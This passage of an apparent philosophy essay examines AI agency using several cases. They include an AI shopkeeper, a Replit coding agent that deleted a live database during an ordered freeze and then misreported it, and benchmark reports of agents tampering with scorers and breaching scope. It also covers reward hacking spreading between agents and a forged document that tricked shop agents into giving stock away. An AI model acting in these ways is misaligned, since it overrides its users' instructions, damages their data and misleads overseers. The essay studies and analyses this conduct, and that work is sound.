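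Suppose Claudius places the $2,000 order with a real dealer. According to the Restatement, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them, so the order would be the company's own, as if the company had sent it by fax. Kolt notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule later, and that legal scholars disagree. Matthew Scherer, for example, points out that agents under agency law are already expected to use discretion and sometimes to go against their instructions. Anthony Bellia thinks that if bots had actual authority, the relationship would no longer be recognisable as one between principal and agent.

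Calling a system an agent could affect who pays for its mistakes. A company can say that its agent exceeded its authority, but it would be odd to say this of a fax machine. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, objects to the agency model for roughly this reason. A principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so the model could free the principal from liability in just those cases where an AI system has got out of control. After an expensive mistake, a company might therefore prefer to call its system an agent rather than a mere tool, and the dealer might prefer the opposite.

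### Why the fit is imperfect

Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems that arise whenever someone delegates work, and doesn't argue that AI agents are agents in law. One problem is that instructions are always incomplete. Kolt's example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without saying which platform to use or what it may sell. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. This part of the law applies quite well to Claudius. Anthropic had allowed it to stock unusual products, so buying tungsten cubes was within its instructions, but selling them below cost was hard to reconcile with making a profit.

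The law's remedies transfer less well to AI agents. A human agent who breaks the rules may lose money or reputation, but Kolt doubts that financial penalties or social disapproval would change what an AI agent does. Monitoring may also fail if the agent works too fast for people to follow or makes decisions they can't interpret.

An agent also owes its principal a duty of loyalty, which means, among other things, that it may not profit secretly from the principal's business or help the other side in a deal. Claudius kept favouring customers over the shop by giving discounts, though it gained nothing from them. Anthropic suspects that this came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Legal scholars usually attribute disloyalty to self-interest, but a rule against self-enrichment does not stop an agent from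 being too generous to others.

It may be unclear who the principal is. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 AI conference, points out that the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the developer who adds instructions and the user all influence what it does. Agency law expects undivided loyalty to one principal unless everyone involved consents to something else. The paper's example is a traveller who tells an airline's AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The agent seems to work for the traveller, but legally the traveller is at best an outsider dealing with the airline. Claudius's customers were in the same position when they asked it to find them a cube. The paper concludes that the company providing the service should count as the legal agent, if anyone does, and take full responsibility for what its AI does.

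In Claudius's case, Anthropic trained the model, Andon Labs helped run it, and Anthropic's employees were the customers. Its instructions added to the confusion by describing Claudius as the *owner*. An owner keeps the profits, bears the losses, and can set prices without anyone's permission. But Claudius couldn't legally own the shop, so any money it lost belonged to someone else.

### Using an ability for a goal

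Even for decision authority in the first sense, a system's choices should have something to do with a goal. Choosing among options isn't enough, since a coin toss does that too. We can't tell from the shop's losses whether Claudius was pursuing profit, because a shopkeeper can try hard and still be bad at the job.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from skill. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it like this:

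GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the result the model would get if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but every measurement contains a random error. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model could average 17 centimetres if it measured as carefully as it can, but actually averages 16.5. It gains 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly and could average only 16 would score 1 if it reached 16, although its towers are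 shorter.

To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For example, they asked a model only to find the height of one block, recorded its errors, and ran 10,000 simulations of how tall a tower it would build with errors of that size. They did this for eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each version. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes the models also had to build the towers while the program replaced a fifth of their moves with random ones and occasionally interrupted them with text from Wikipedia.

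Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given tower, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't eliminate the shortfall. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

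Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran the shop in its first month, was one of the two most goal-directed models tested, yet it ran the shop badly. Stacking five blocks takes minutes and may be a poor guide to managing a business for a month. The score also measures only how a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may give a model other goals. If Claudius was pursuing its customers' satisfaction as well as profit, it could have been quite goal-directed and still have lost money. But its habit of quoting prices without researching them, even though it had a search tool, looks a lot like the models' failure to take enough measurements. Anthropic's instruction to check prices first made Claudius use an ability it already had.

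A newer test also looks inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, finds its way through mazes. The model made more mistakes when mazes were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the door was removed, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. When a maze had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

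Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs, called probes, to recover a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity. The map included approximate positions for the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted it. In a purely behavioural test, a wrong turn could mean that the model isn't pursuing the goal or that it is pursuing it with a bad map. Probes help separate these explanations, because if the map is wrong and the move makes sense on that map, the second is better. Nobody has done this for a model running a shop, where the map would have to include wholesale prices and what customers will pay for each item.

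### Scoring the shopkeeper

Goal-directedness is one of the seven capacities in Chai and Railton's graded account of agency. The full list is:

1. representation of the environment, of the system's own state and of what it could do;
2. goal-directedness;
3. expectation, which means assigning expected values to the available options;
4. decision-making;
5. planning and self-monitoring;
6. learning from the difference between what the system expected and what happened;
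7. autonomy, or exercising the other six without outside control.

A system can have each of these to a different degree, so Chai and Railton describe it with a profile instead of a single score. A sponge larva can swim towards light and find a place to settle, so they see little reason to deny that even it is an agent, as long as we keep its limitations in mind. Claudius had a much higher profile than a larva, but its sixth capacity was noticeably weak, as its discounts show.

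Bent also uses a profile, but rates each of five dimensions as threshold, intermediate or advanced, which makes the shop easier to score. Claudius meets Bent's minimum requirements, since it changed prices and stock, worked towards a goal in several steps and kept notes. The ratings below follow Bent's rating of an AI personal assistant as intermediate on every dimension except learning.

| Dimension | First phase | Second phase | Main reason |
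|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Intermediate | Intermediate | It used several digital tools, but people did all the physical work. |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Threshold | Intermediate | It got better at balancing prices, costs and delivery times. |
| Temporal coherence | Threshold | Intermediate | It first relied on notes, and later had proper records of customers and costs. |
| Learning and adaptation | Threshold | Threshold | Most of the improvement came from people changing the system. |
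| Autonomy | Intermediate | Intermediate | It handled routine business, but people had to rescue it from unusual situations. |

Another judge could reasonably disagree with some of these ratings, because Bent doesn't specify whether to rate a system's design or its performance. That makes the scale only moderately precise. Someone rating design might give Claudius "intermediate" for temporal coherence in the first phase because it had a tool for keeping notes from the beginning, while someone rating performance would point to the discounts that came back within days.

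The scale also doesn't measure permission. If Anthropic had given Claudius a company credit card with a $50 limit and then raised it to $50,000, none of the five ratings would clearly have changed, though a mistake could have cost a thousand times as much. Bent mentions a proposal that separates "agenticity", how well a system can achieve complex goals with little supervision, from "agentiality", how far it is actually authorised to represent the user. Anyone deciding how closely to watch an AI shopkeeper needs to know both.

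Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that we should give up thresholds for agency altogether. They think agency comes in different kinds and degrees, and that insisting on one sharp criterion gets in the way of careful thought about the ethics of particular systems. Philosophers tend to take adult humans as their standard and conclude that no machine is an agent, while technologists tend to deny any important difference between what people and machines do. Both positions lead people to stop asking what a given system can do to the people around it. One of Symons and Abumusab's examples is an AI system that attends meetings in a user's place. If everybody sends one, meetings will change whether or not the system is "really" an agent.

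The shop supports them on this point. Formosa and colleagues, who deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, would presumably give the same verdict on Claudius in both phases, which would leave out nearly everything Anthropic learned between June and December. But the metal dealer still can't tell from a profile whether the company owes $2,000.

### Authority that someone can withdraw

Anthropic could have closed the shop or overruled Claudius at any moment, but authority can be real even when someone else grants it and can take it away. A human shop manager's authority is like this too. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss a manager at any time without giving a reason, and a principal can generally revoke an agent's authority even if doing so breaks a contract. Until then, the manager's orders still commit the company.

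It matters more whether a decision takes effect without further approval. When Claudius changed the price of a drink, the new price applied unless somebody stepped in. In the second phase, Anthropic deliberately gave it no way to pay for purchases, so that it would always have to check with a person first. Claudius therefore decided prices but only recommended purchases. A person who approves every recommendation without reading it isn't deciding much either. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that a provider could exploit this by making users approve an AI agent's actions afterwards, so that any harm looks like the user's own decision.

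Claudius still differs from the manager in how much an employer or owner can take away. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* separates a mandate, which is the authority to act for a principal, from ownership, which includes the power to shut the system down. A customer might hold the mandate while a vendor holds ownership. An employer can end a manager's mandate, but the manager keeps her ability to make decisions, and she can take another job or argue that the dismissal was unfair. Anthropic could end Claudius's mandate, remove its tools, rewrite its goals or replace the model, and it did several of these between the two phases. The manager also agreed to the job and can resign.

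This makes Claudius much more dependent than an employee, but it can still have authority in the first sense. If a manager's employer could rewrite her goals overnight, she would still be the one setting prices the next day. We might reasonably hold the employer responsible for those prices, though, since it chose the goals that led to them.

An AI agent can also have its permission taken away by someone with no right to do so. In the second phase, Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal run a version of the shop in their newsroom. Claudius received an official-looking document, apparently AI-generated, in which the shop's board supposedly suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed it to Seymour, the two agents discussed it, and Seymour gave in, so everything in the shop became free. A forged letter might also fool a human manager,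 but it wouldn't change her actual authority, because it didn't come from her employer.

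## A coding agent that deleted a live database: what constraint has to do with agency

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, despite a genuine order to change nothing. This differs from the case of Claudius's shop, which gave everything away because its agents obeyed a forged order.

The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. Replit's users describe the app they want, and an AI agent writes and runs the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts over about a week. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He had spent $607.70 on top of his subscription in three and a half days. The next day he complained that the agent had hidden bugs by inventing data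 and reports, and had lied about a test.

Lemkin had by then declared a "code and action freeze", so the agent wasn't supposed to change anything without his permission. During the freeze, a database query came back empty, and the agent responded with commands that destroyed the live data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had given eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters, though The Register quotes him on these warnings just after describing another fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

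When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked, had violated his "explicit trust and instructions", and had "destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025). It added that Replit's rollback feature couldn't help because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune says he recovered the data manually, but his own post credits the rollback. SaaStr calls the agent's claim about the rollback a deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have guessed. The claim about "months of work" was also doubtful, since Lemkin had been building the app for nine days.

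On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit apps had used one database for both testing and live customer data. Replit then separated the two, made it easier to restore old versions, gave the agent access to the documentation, and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The agent's sessions now connect to the development database, according to Replit's current documentation. SaaStr welcomed most of these changes but pointed out that Replit still didn't enforce code freezes. Lemkin had posted on 20 July that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a platform, and the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

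### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

Amazon disputes a similar story about its coding tool, Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to Reuters' summary of the report, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon confirms an interruption but blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the fault affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused it. The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. Amazon says the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely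 false. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Amazon and the Financial Times could both be largely right. The engineer's permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it deleted it instead of making a smaller repair. Amazon points out that a human engineer with the same permissions could have done the same thing, but the company would surely have asked that engineer why.

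### Barriers, instructions and norms

"Constraint" can mean at least three things that might have prevented these deletions. A barrier makes an act impossible or makes attempts at it fail. For example, now that Replit has separated the databases, a deletion during testing should destroy only test data. An instruction tells a system not to do something it can do, as Lemkin's freeze did. A norm is a standard that a system holds itself to, even without a recent reminder.

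A system can violate instructions and norms, but not barriers. When a flood breaks a dam, the barrier has failed, but the water hasn't disobeyed anyone. Climbing over a fence is a violation only if somebody has told people to keep out, or if the climber accepts that they should keep out. On the published accounts, Kiro didn't violate anything. Amazon says a barrier was missing, and nobody has reported that an engineer told Kiro to leave the environment alone.

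A system can disobey an instruction only if it can take the instruction into account. If the owner of a thermostat tells it to leave the heating off and the heating still comes on, the thermostat hasn't disobeyed, because it can't respond to what the owner says. We could test a coding agent for this ability by starting it many times from the same state and including the code-freeze instruction in half the runs. Suppose it deleted the database in 30 per cent of runs without the instruction and 3 per cent of runs with it. The instruction clearly influenced the agent, so it makes sense to call the remaining deletions disobedience. If the figure was 30 per cent either way, the instruction had no effect. We can't tell from a single deletion which of these cases describes Replit's agent.

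Violations are modest evidence of agency because if a system can break an instruction that usually guides it, its behaviour depends on more than what is physically possible for it. A planet never departs from the law of gravity, so nobody thinks it is following a rule. Barriers provide no evidence of agency. When Replit separated its databases, for example, it changed what the agent could damage but left the agent itself much the same.

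A system violates a norm of its own only if it also treats the breach as a mistake by its own standards. A programmer who believes that nobody should touch live data during a freeze, but does so in a moment of alarm, would probably stop as soon as she realised, tell the customer, and look for a backup before anyone asked her to. Replit's agent spoke like such a person only when Lemkin questioned it, and SaaStr says the agent first tried to conceal the deletion. A model that has learned to be agreeable will readily apologise to an angry customer, so the apology is weak evidence that the agent held the norm.

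### Three arguments that agents must be constrained

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* lists constraint as one of five elements that a system must have, at least in part, to be an agent. The others are perception, intent, feedback, and a capacity to weigh what matters in the situation. According to the paper, a capable system can also "lose agency" if its behaviour drifts outside what it was authorised to do. That may be a useful warning to designers of personal assistants, but it would mean that Replit's agent became less of an agent by deleting the database, which is an odd way to describe harm.

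The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives a deeper reason in her book *Self-Constitution* (2009). She thinks that agents constitute themselves by binding themselves to principles, and her argument goes roughly like this:

1. An action has to come from the agent as a whole. If a craving or a twitch moves someone's hand, something inside the person produced the movement, but the person didn't act.
2. People have many impulses that pull in different directions. If whichever impulse is strongest simply wins, there is nothing for the "whole" to be, beyond a heap of impulses.
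3. So there must be something about the person that decides between the impulses. This requires a principle that applies to other cases as well. If someone wills a thing only for this one occasion, without implying anything about any similar occasion, nothing distinguishes the person's decision from the victory of an impulse.
4. Therefore, by committing themselves to principles, people make themselves into agents who can act.

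Suppose the programmer feels the same alarm at an empty query and wants to delete things. If she leaves the data alone because she promised to, and would do so again in similar circumstances, *she* has decided something. If she does whatever her alarm makes her do, it is less clear on Korsgaard's view that she has. The principle she acts on must also be one she could break, because a principle nobody could fail to follow wouldn't guide anyone.

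One objection is that nobody could then act badly, because breaking the principle would stop them from being an agent. Korsgaard replies that action comes in degrees. A bad action is still an action, though a defective one, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. This seems sensible, but it turns what looked like a threshold into a matter of degree. In another objection, David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent in Korsgaard's sense if they could instead be a "shmagent", who does much the same things without being committed to any principles. Lemkin could ask something similar, since a shmagent can also delete a database.

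Constraint has a different meaning in biology. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio, 2015) defines it as something that affects a process but stays the same while the process runs. A pipe, for example, constrains the water flowing through it. In a cell, an enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out unchanged, while the membrane keeps the ingredients from drifting away. Both eventually wear out, and the cell has to replace them. It can do so because enzymes help build the membrane's fatty molecules, and the membrane holds together the materials for new enzymes.

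A set of constraints has closure if each constraint depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it. Plumbing doesn't have closure because the water doesn't make the pipes. In *Biological Autonomy* (2015), Mossio and Alvaro Moreno argue that an agent is a system with closure in which some of the constraints also regulate how the system interacts with its environment.

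The OpenClaw agents met a small part of the requirement for closure, since they could rewrite the instruction files that guided them. But the model's weights and the servers also constrained what the agents did, and neither depended on anything the agents maintained. Replit's agent was no closer to meeting the requirement. Deleting the database damaged Lemkin's business but nothing that kept the agent running.

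Closure defines exactly what it means for a living thing to maintain itself. It may explain how a living thing can have standards of its own, which Barandiaran and Almendros also require. But it doesn't show that agents have to follow rules. A membrane is a barrier, and a molecule that leaks through it hasn't broken a rule. Korsgaard and the biologists both say that agents constrain themselves, but her constraints are commitments that an agent can break, while theirs are structures that it has to rebuild.

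Kahl's argument about "continuity pressure" falls somewhere between the two. An agent often has to choose between futures that exclude one another. Someone who moves abroad for work instead of staying near a sick parent has to go on living as the person who made that choice and judge later choices from that position. Kahl thinks agency is a response to this pressure to remain a single evaluator. Planning can't create this unity, because a planner already needs a settled standard for ranking the futures. Kahl applies this to language models with tools, programs that learn from rewards, groups of cooperating agents and institutions' decision systems. All of them may pursue a standard very effectively, but if someone else specified it, the standard isn't their own.

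This fits the coding agent fairly well. Lemkin wanted both a finished app and a freeze, and the agent had to deal with the conflict between them. But nothing required it to answer later for how it had done so, and it broke the next freeze too. It is hard to say what authorship involves. An employee who obeys a freeze at work didn't write that rule either, and most people get their deepest standards from their parents. Presumably the employee can make the rule her own by accepting it. Kahl's account therefore needs a way to tell when a system has made a rule its own, without first deciding whether the system is responsible. Otherwise the account fails the test of independence.

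### Wantons, foxes and spiders

Impulsive creatures are a problem for the view that all agents hold themselves to norms. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called someone a "wanton" if they have desires but don't care which of them they act on. He contrasted two drug addicts. One hates the addiction and tries to resist the craving, while the other takes the drug without any view about whether he should act on the craving. Frankfurt considered the second addict a wanton, along with small children and all non-human animals.

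But the wanton addict can still find a dealer, steal money for the drug, and hide from the police, and it would be strange to deny that he did these things. A fox that breaks into a henhouse is also acting, and so is a spider that walks across a table. Frankfurt pointed out that the spider's legs would make similar movements if a boy were pulling them with strings. The spider is acting when it guides the movement itself, which it can do without thinking about how it ought to behave.

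Korsgaard also counts the fox and the spider as agents. An animal's instincts determine how it responds to what it perceives, so in her view they are, in a sense, its principles, even though the animal didn't choose them. This is plausible, but it makes the condition much easier to meet. If instincts count, it isn't obvious why the tendencies a model gets from training shouldn't. She could reply that instincts serve the animal's own life, while the model's tendencies serve people's purposes. But then her argument depends on self-maintenance as much as on principles.

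Her answer doesn't cover the addict, who isn't simply following instinct. She could call what he does defective action, but a defective action is still something he did. So it seems a system can act without holding itself to any norm. Norms may matter more for blame than for action, since we have little reason to reproach a creature that can't see anything wrong in what it did. That would explain why it sounds natural to say that Replit's agent deleted the database, but much less natural to say that it should be ashamed.

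### How often agents break the rules of a task

We can learn little from one deletion about how reliably agents stay within limits. In December 2026 Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary tasks. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

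| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent. Small differences don't mean much, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance, so how well an agent keeps to the rules depends a great deal on the model.

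Even at the best rate, a company that gave Astra 100 tasks like these would have about a 55 per cent chance of seeing at least one cheat, if the runs were independent. One scenario is close to what happened to Lemkin. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

As Faisal describes it, the file scenario doesn't seem to depend on an explicit instruction to leave other teams' files alone. A considerate colleague would know not to delete them. The rate therefore combines disobedience with failures to apply an unstated standard. It measures how often agents behave acceptably, which is what a customer needs to know, but it doesn't show whether they do so because they hold a norm, are following an instruction, or expect someone to check.

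Rates also depend on the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which models had to find a hidden code by hacking into a simulated system while staying within a defined scope. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't the target. A setup mistake made one task impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

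In some runs the model explicitly considered whether a step would be cheating, and then took it. It may still have had a norm against cheating, because people also break standards they hold. Someone on a diet may decide that cake would break it and eat the cake anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and it is possible only for someone who has a standard to fall short of. Since neither a breach nor good behaviour shows whether a norm is present, we have to find out what makes the behaviour change.

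An agent's behaviour can depend heavily on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The habit also carried over to a new problem, where the agents could see no earlier work. There, 70 per cent of those that had previously seen a cheat accepted went on cheating, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. People copy their colleagues' bad habits too, but seeing a cheat rejected would surely put off someone who thought cheating was wrong. Many of these agents seem to have taken the cheat mainly as a hint about how to do the task.

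The most direct evidence about motives comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI safety. A model that aims to do what its developers intend behaves just like one that aims for a high score, as long as the scoring rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the other learned that it rewarded honesty. They kept this information out of the prompt because a capable model might have recognised the test and behaved accordingly.

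Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved during capabilities training that included no safety training. In a late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. In an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would earn a high score.

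These models were unfinished, and Højmark and colleagues don't show that a released model such as Astra is honest for the same reason. But the late version would have looked trustworthy in a test that rewarded honesty, breaking its promises only 9 per cent of the time. A customer like Lemkin can't see what an agent believes about graders. Separate databases protect the live data whatever the agent believes, while an instruction to leave the data alone works only if the agent has some reason to comply.

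## A corporation: responsibility without a single mind

The corporation is the only artificial entity that most people and most legal systems already treat as responsible in its own right. People blame companies for what they do, and courts fine them, even though companies have no conscience to examine and, like AI agents, don't follow a rule just because somebody has written it down. This makes the corporation a natural model for anyone who thinks an AI agent could be responsible too.

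Holding a company itself responsible has not always been easy. In 1987 almost 200 people died when the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry, sank in the English Channel. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, recounts that an official inquiry found the ferry company extremely sloppy, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. The law first required a guilty individual, so the organisation's failings counted for little. Britain changed the law in 2007, and a company can now be guilty of manslaughter for gross failures in how its senior managers organise its work.

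Some philosophers think only individual people can be responsible, so if nobody at the ferry company did anything bad enough, there is no more blame to assign. List disagrees, but admits that it would be a mistake to blame a company merely because somebody ought to be responsible. The company has to be the kind of thing that can bear responsibility. If a freak stampede injures people in a town centre and nobody did anything wrong, then no person is responsible, and neither is the crowd as a whole.

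### When a group is an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit set out their theory in *Group Agency* (2011). List's version has three conditions for an intentional agent, none of which mentions groups:

- representation: it has states that encode how things are, which play the role of beliefs;
- motivation: it has states that encode how it would like things to be, which play the role of goals;
- action: it can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

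A ferry company has sales forecasts, profit targets and ships, so it seems to qualify as an agent. But List accepts that a thermostat also qualifies, and a sceptic can say that a company's "beliefs" are only shorthand for what its members believe. List replies that economists can't explain what firms do without treating them as agents, which gives us a provisional reason to think they are. The strength of that reason depends on how good the alternative explanations are. A more direct reply to the sceptic comes from a voting problem.

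Suppose three directors of a ferry company have to decide whether to fit a light that warns the captain when the ship's doors are open. They agree that the company should fit it if crews sometimes sail with the doors open and the light would prevent this, and not otherwise.

| | Do crews sail with the doors open? | Would a light prevent it? | Should the company fit one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
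| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the company adopted the majority view on every question, it couldn't explain its decision to a safety inspector. One solution is for the directors to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, but then the company fits the light although two of its three directors are against it. Or they could vote only on the conclusion, but then the company would have no agreed reason for not fitting the light.

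List describes a court in which the conflict is even sharper. The defendant is liable if and only if three premises are true, and each of the three judges rejects a different one. Every premise therefore wins by two votes to one. If the court votes on the premises, it finds the defendant liable, even though all three judges think the defendant is not.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no method of combining judgments on connected questions can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of views from each member, give every member equal weight, treat every question the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent result. Voting on the premises doesn't treat every question the same way, because it ignores what members think about the conclusion.

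So "the company decided to fit the light" can't always mean that most directors thought it should. This doesn't prove that the company has a mind, because the directors still have to choose a procedure, and they may do so as three individuals with their own motives.

### Fit to be held responsible

A fox is an agent too, and we don't blame it for killing hens. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, therefore adds three conditions for being "fit to be held responsible", a phrase from Pettit:

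- moral agency: it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments;
- knowledge: it has the information it needs to make such judgments, or reasonable access to it;
- control: it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

A well-run company can meet all three conditions. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, it can find out about the risks it creates, and its board can reject a dangerous plan. Pettit calls such a company "conversable", meaning outsiders can challenge it with moral reasons and get reasons in reply. List regards a group agent as, in effect, an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics, so the same conditions should apply to both.

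Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, met the conditions for intentional agency fairly well, since it kept track of stock, had the goal of making a profit and set prices. It also had reasonable access to information, even when it didn't search for it, and it controlled its prices. Moral agency is harder to establish. The shop's agents were ready to make the illegal onion contract until someone told them about the law, so they could respond to at least some reasons. But after agreeing with an employee's criticism of its discounts, Claudius failed to keep to that judgment and was offering them again within days.

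We hold a ferry company responsible even if it maintains its ships only to avoid fines. A model's motives don't seem to disqualify it either. In the experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, whether a model kept a promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader would reward, which is not very different from the company's concern about fines. The company's main advantage over a model is that it can turn a judgment into a lasting procedure. If the board decides that no ship may sail with its doors open, it can change the manual, train the crews, and pay someone to check.

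### The checklist for free will

Control over one's choices sounds like free will, which many people would say no machine has. List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a system has free will if it has intentional agency, alternative possibilities to choose from, and causal control over what it does, and that we should credit a system with these if doing so explains its behaviour better than the alternatives. Claudius's order of tungsten cubes is a good test case.

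*Intentional agency.* Claudius ordered the cubes because its goal was to stock popular products and it judged that the cubes were popular. An engineer could list the few trillion multiplications inside the model, but the list wouldn't explain why it ordered cubes instead of chocolate milk.

*Alternative possibilities.* List argues that a computer can have a real choice even though its state fixes what it does next, because that is true only at the level of the detailed calculations. At a higher level, we describe Claudius as a shopkeeper with some money and a customer who wants a cube. Many detailed states fit that description, and some lead to an order and others to a refusal. Both options are therefore open at the level at which Claudius is an agent. List says the same of people, whose brains may also be deterministic. But a tossed coin can also land either way when we describe it coarsely,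 so this condition means little without the other two.

A system's intention has causal control over its action if the system wouldn't have acted without the intention, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. If a customer leaving out a comma would have made Claudius cancel the order, its intention wasn't in control. Researchers could test this by replaying the conversation with small changes.

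List denies that thermostats and simple chess programs have free will, because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice. The chess program is a doubtful case. We can describe it as a device that always moves to the highest-scoring next position, but the score encodes the program's goal, so the explanation may still depend on goals. List mentions this objection in a footnote. The checklist is only moderately precise, because two informed judges could disagree about when an explanation needs to mention choice.

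An AI agent that behaves coherently can probably pass this test for free will. In List's view, companies also pass, and some animals may too. Free will in this sense is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires moral agency. Keshet, who thinks free will requires intrinsic meaning, would reject the whole approach.

### What a company has that an AI agent lacks

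The biggest differences between a company and an AI agent are in what the law and other people have given them.

| | The ferry company | Claudius |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | It owns money and ships, which a court can take. | None. Any money in the shop belonged to others. |
| Officers | Its directors have duties and must answer for it. | None of its own. |
| Standing in court | It can sue, and others can sue it. | None. |
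| Identity | A public register says which company it is. | People can copy, merge or replace its files and model. |

A fine works because a company has money and tries to keep it. Its officers can explain what happened, apologise and change how the company works. The register also solves a problem that arose with Ash. Copying a company's files doesn't create a second company, and the company still owes its debts after every director has been replaced.

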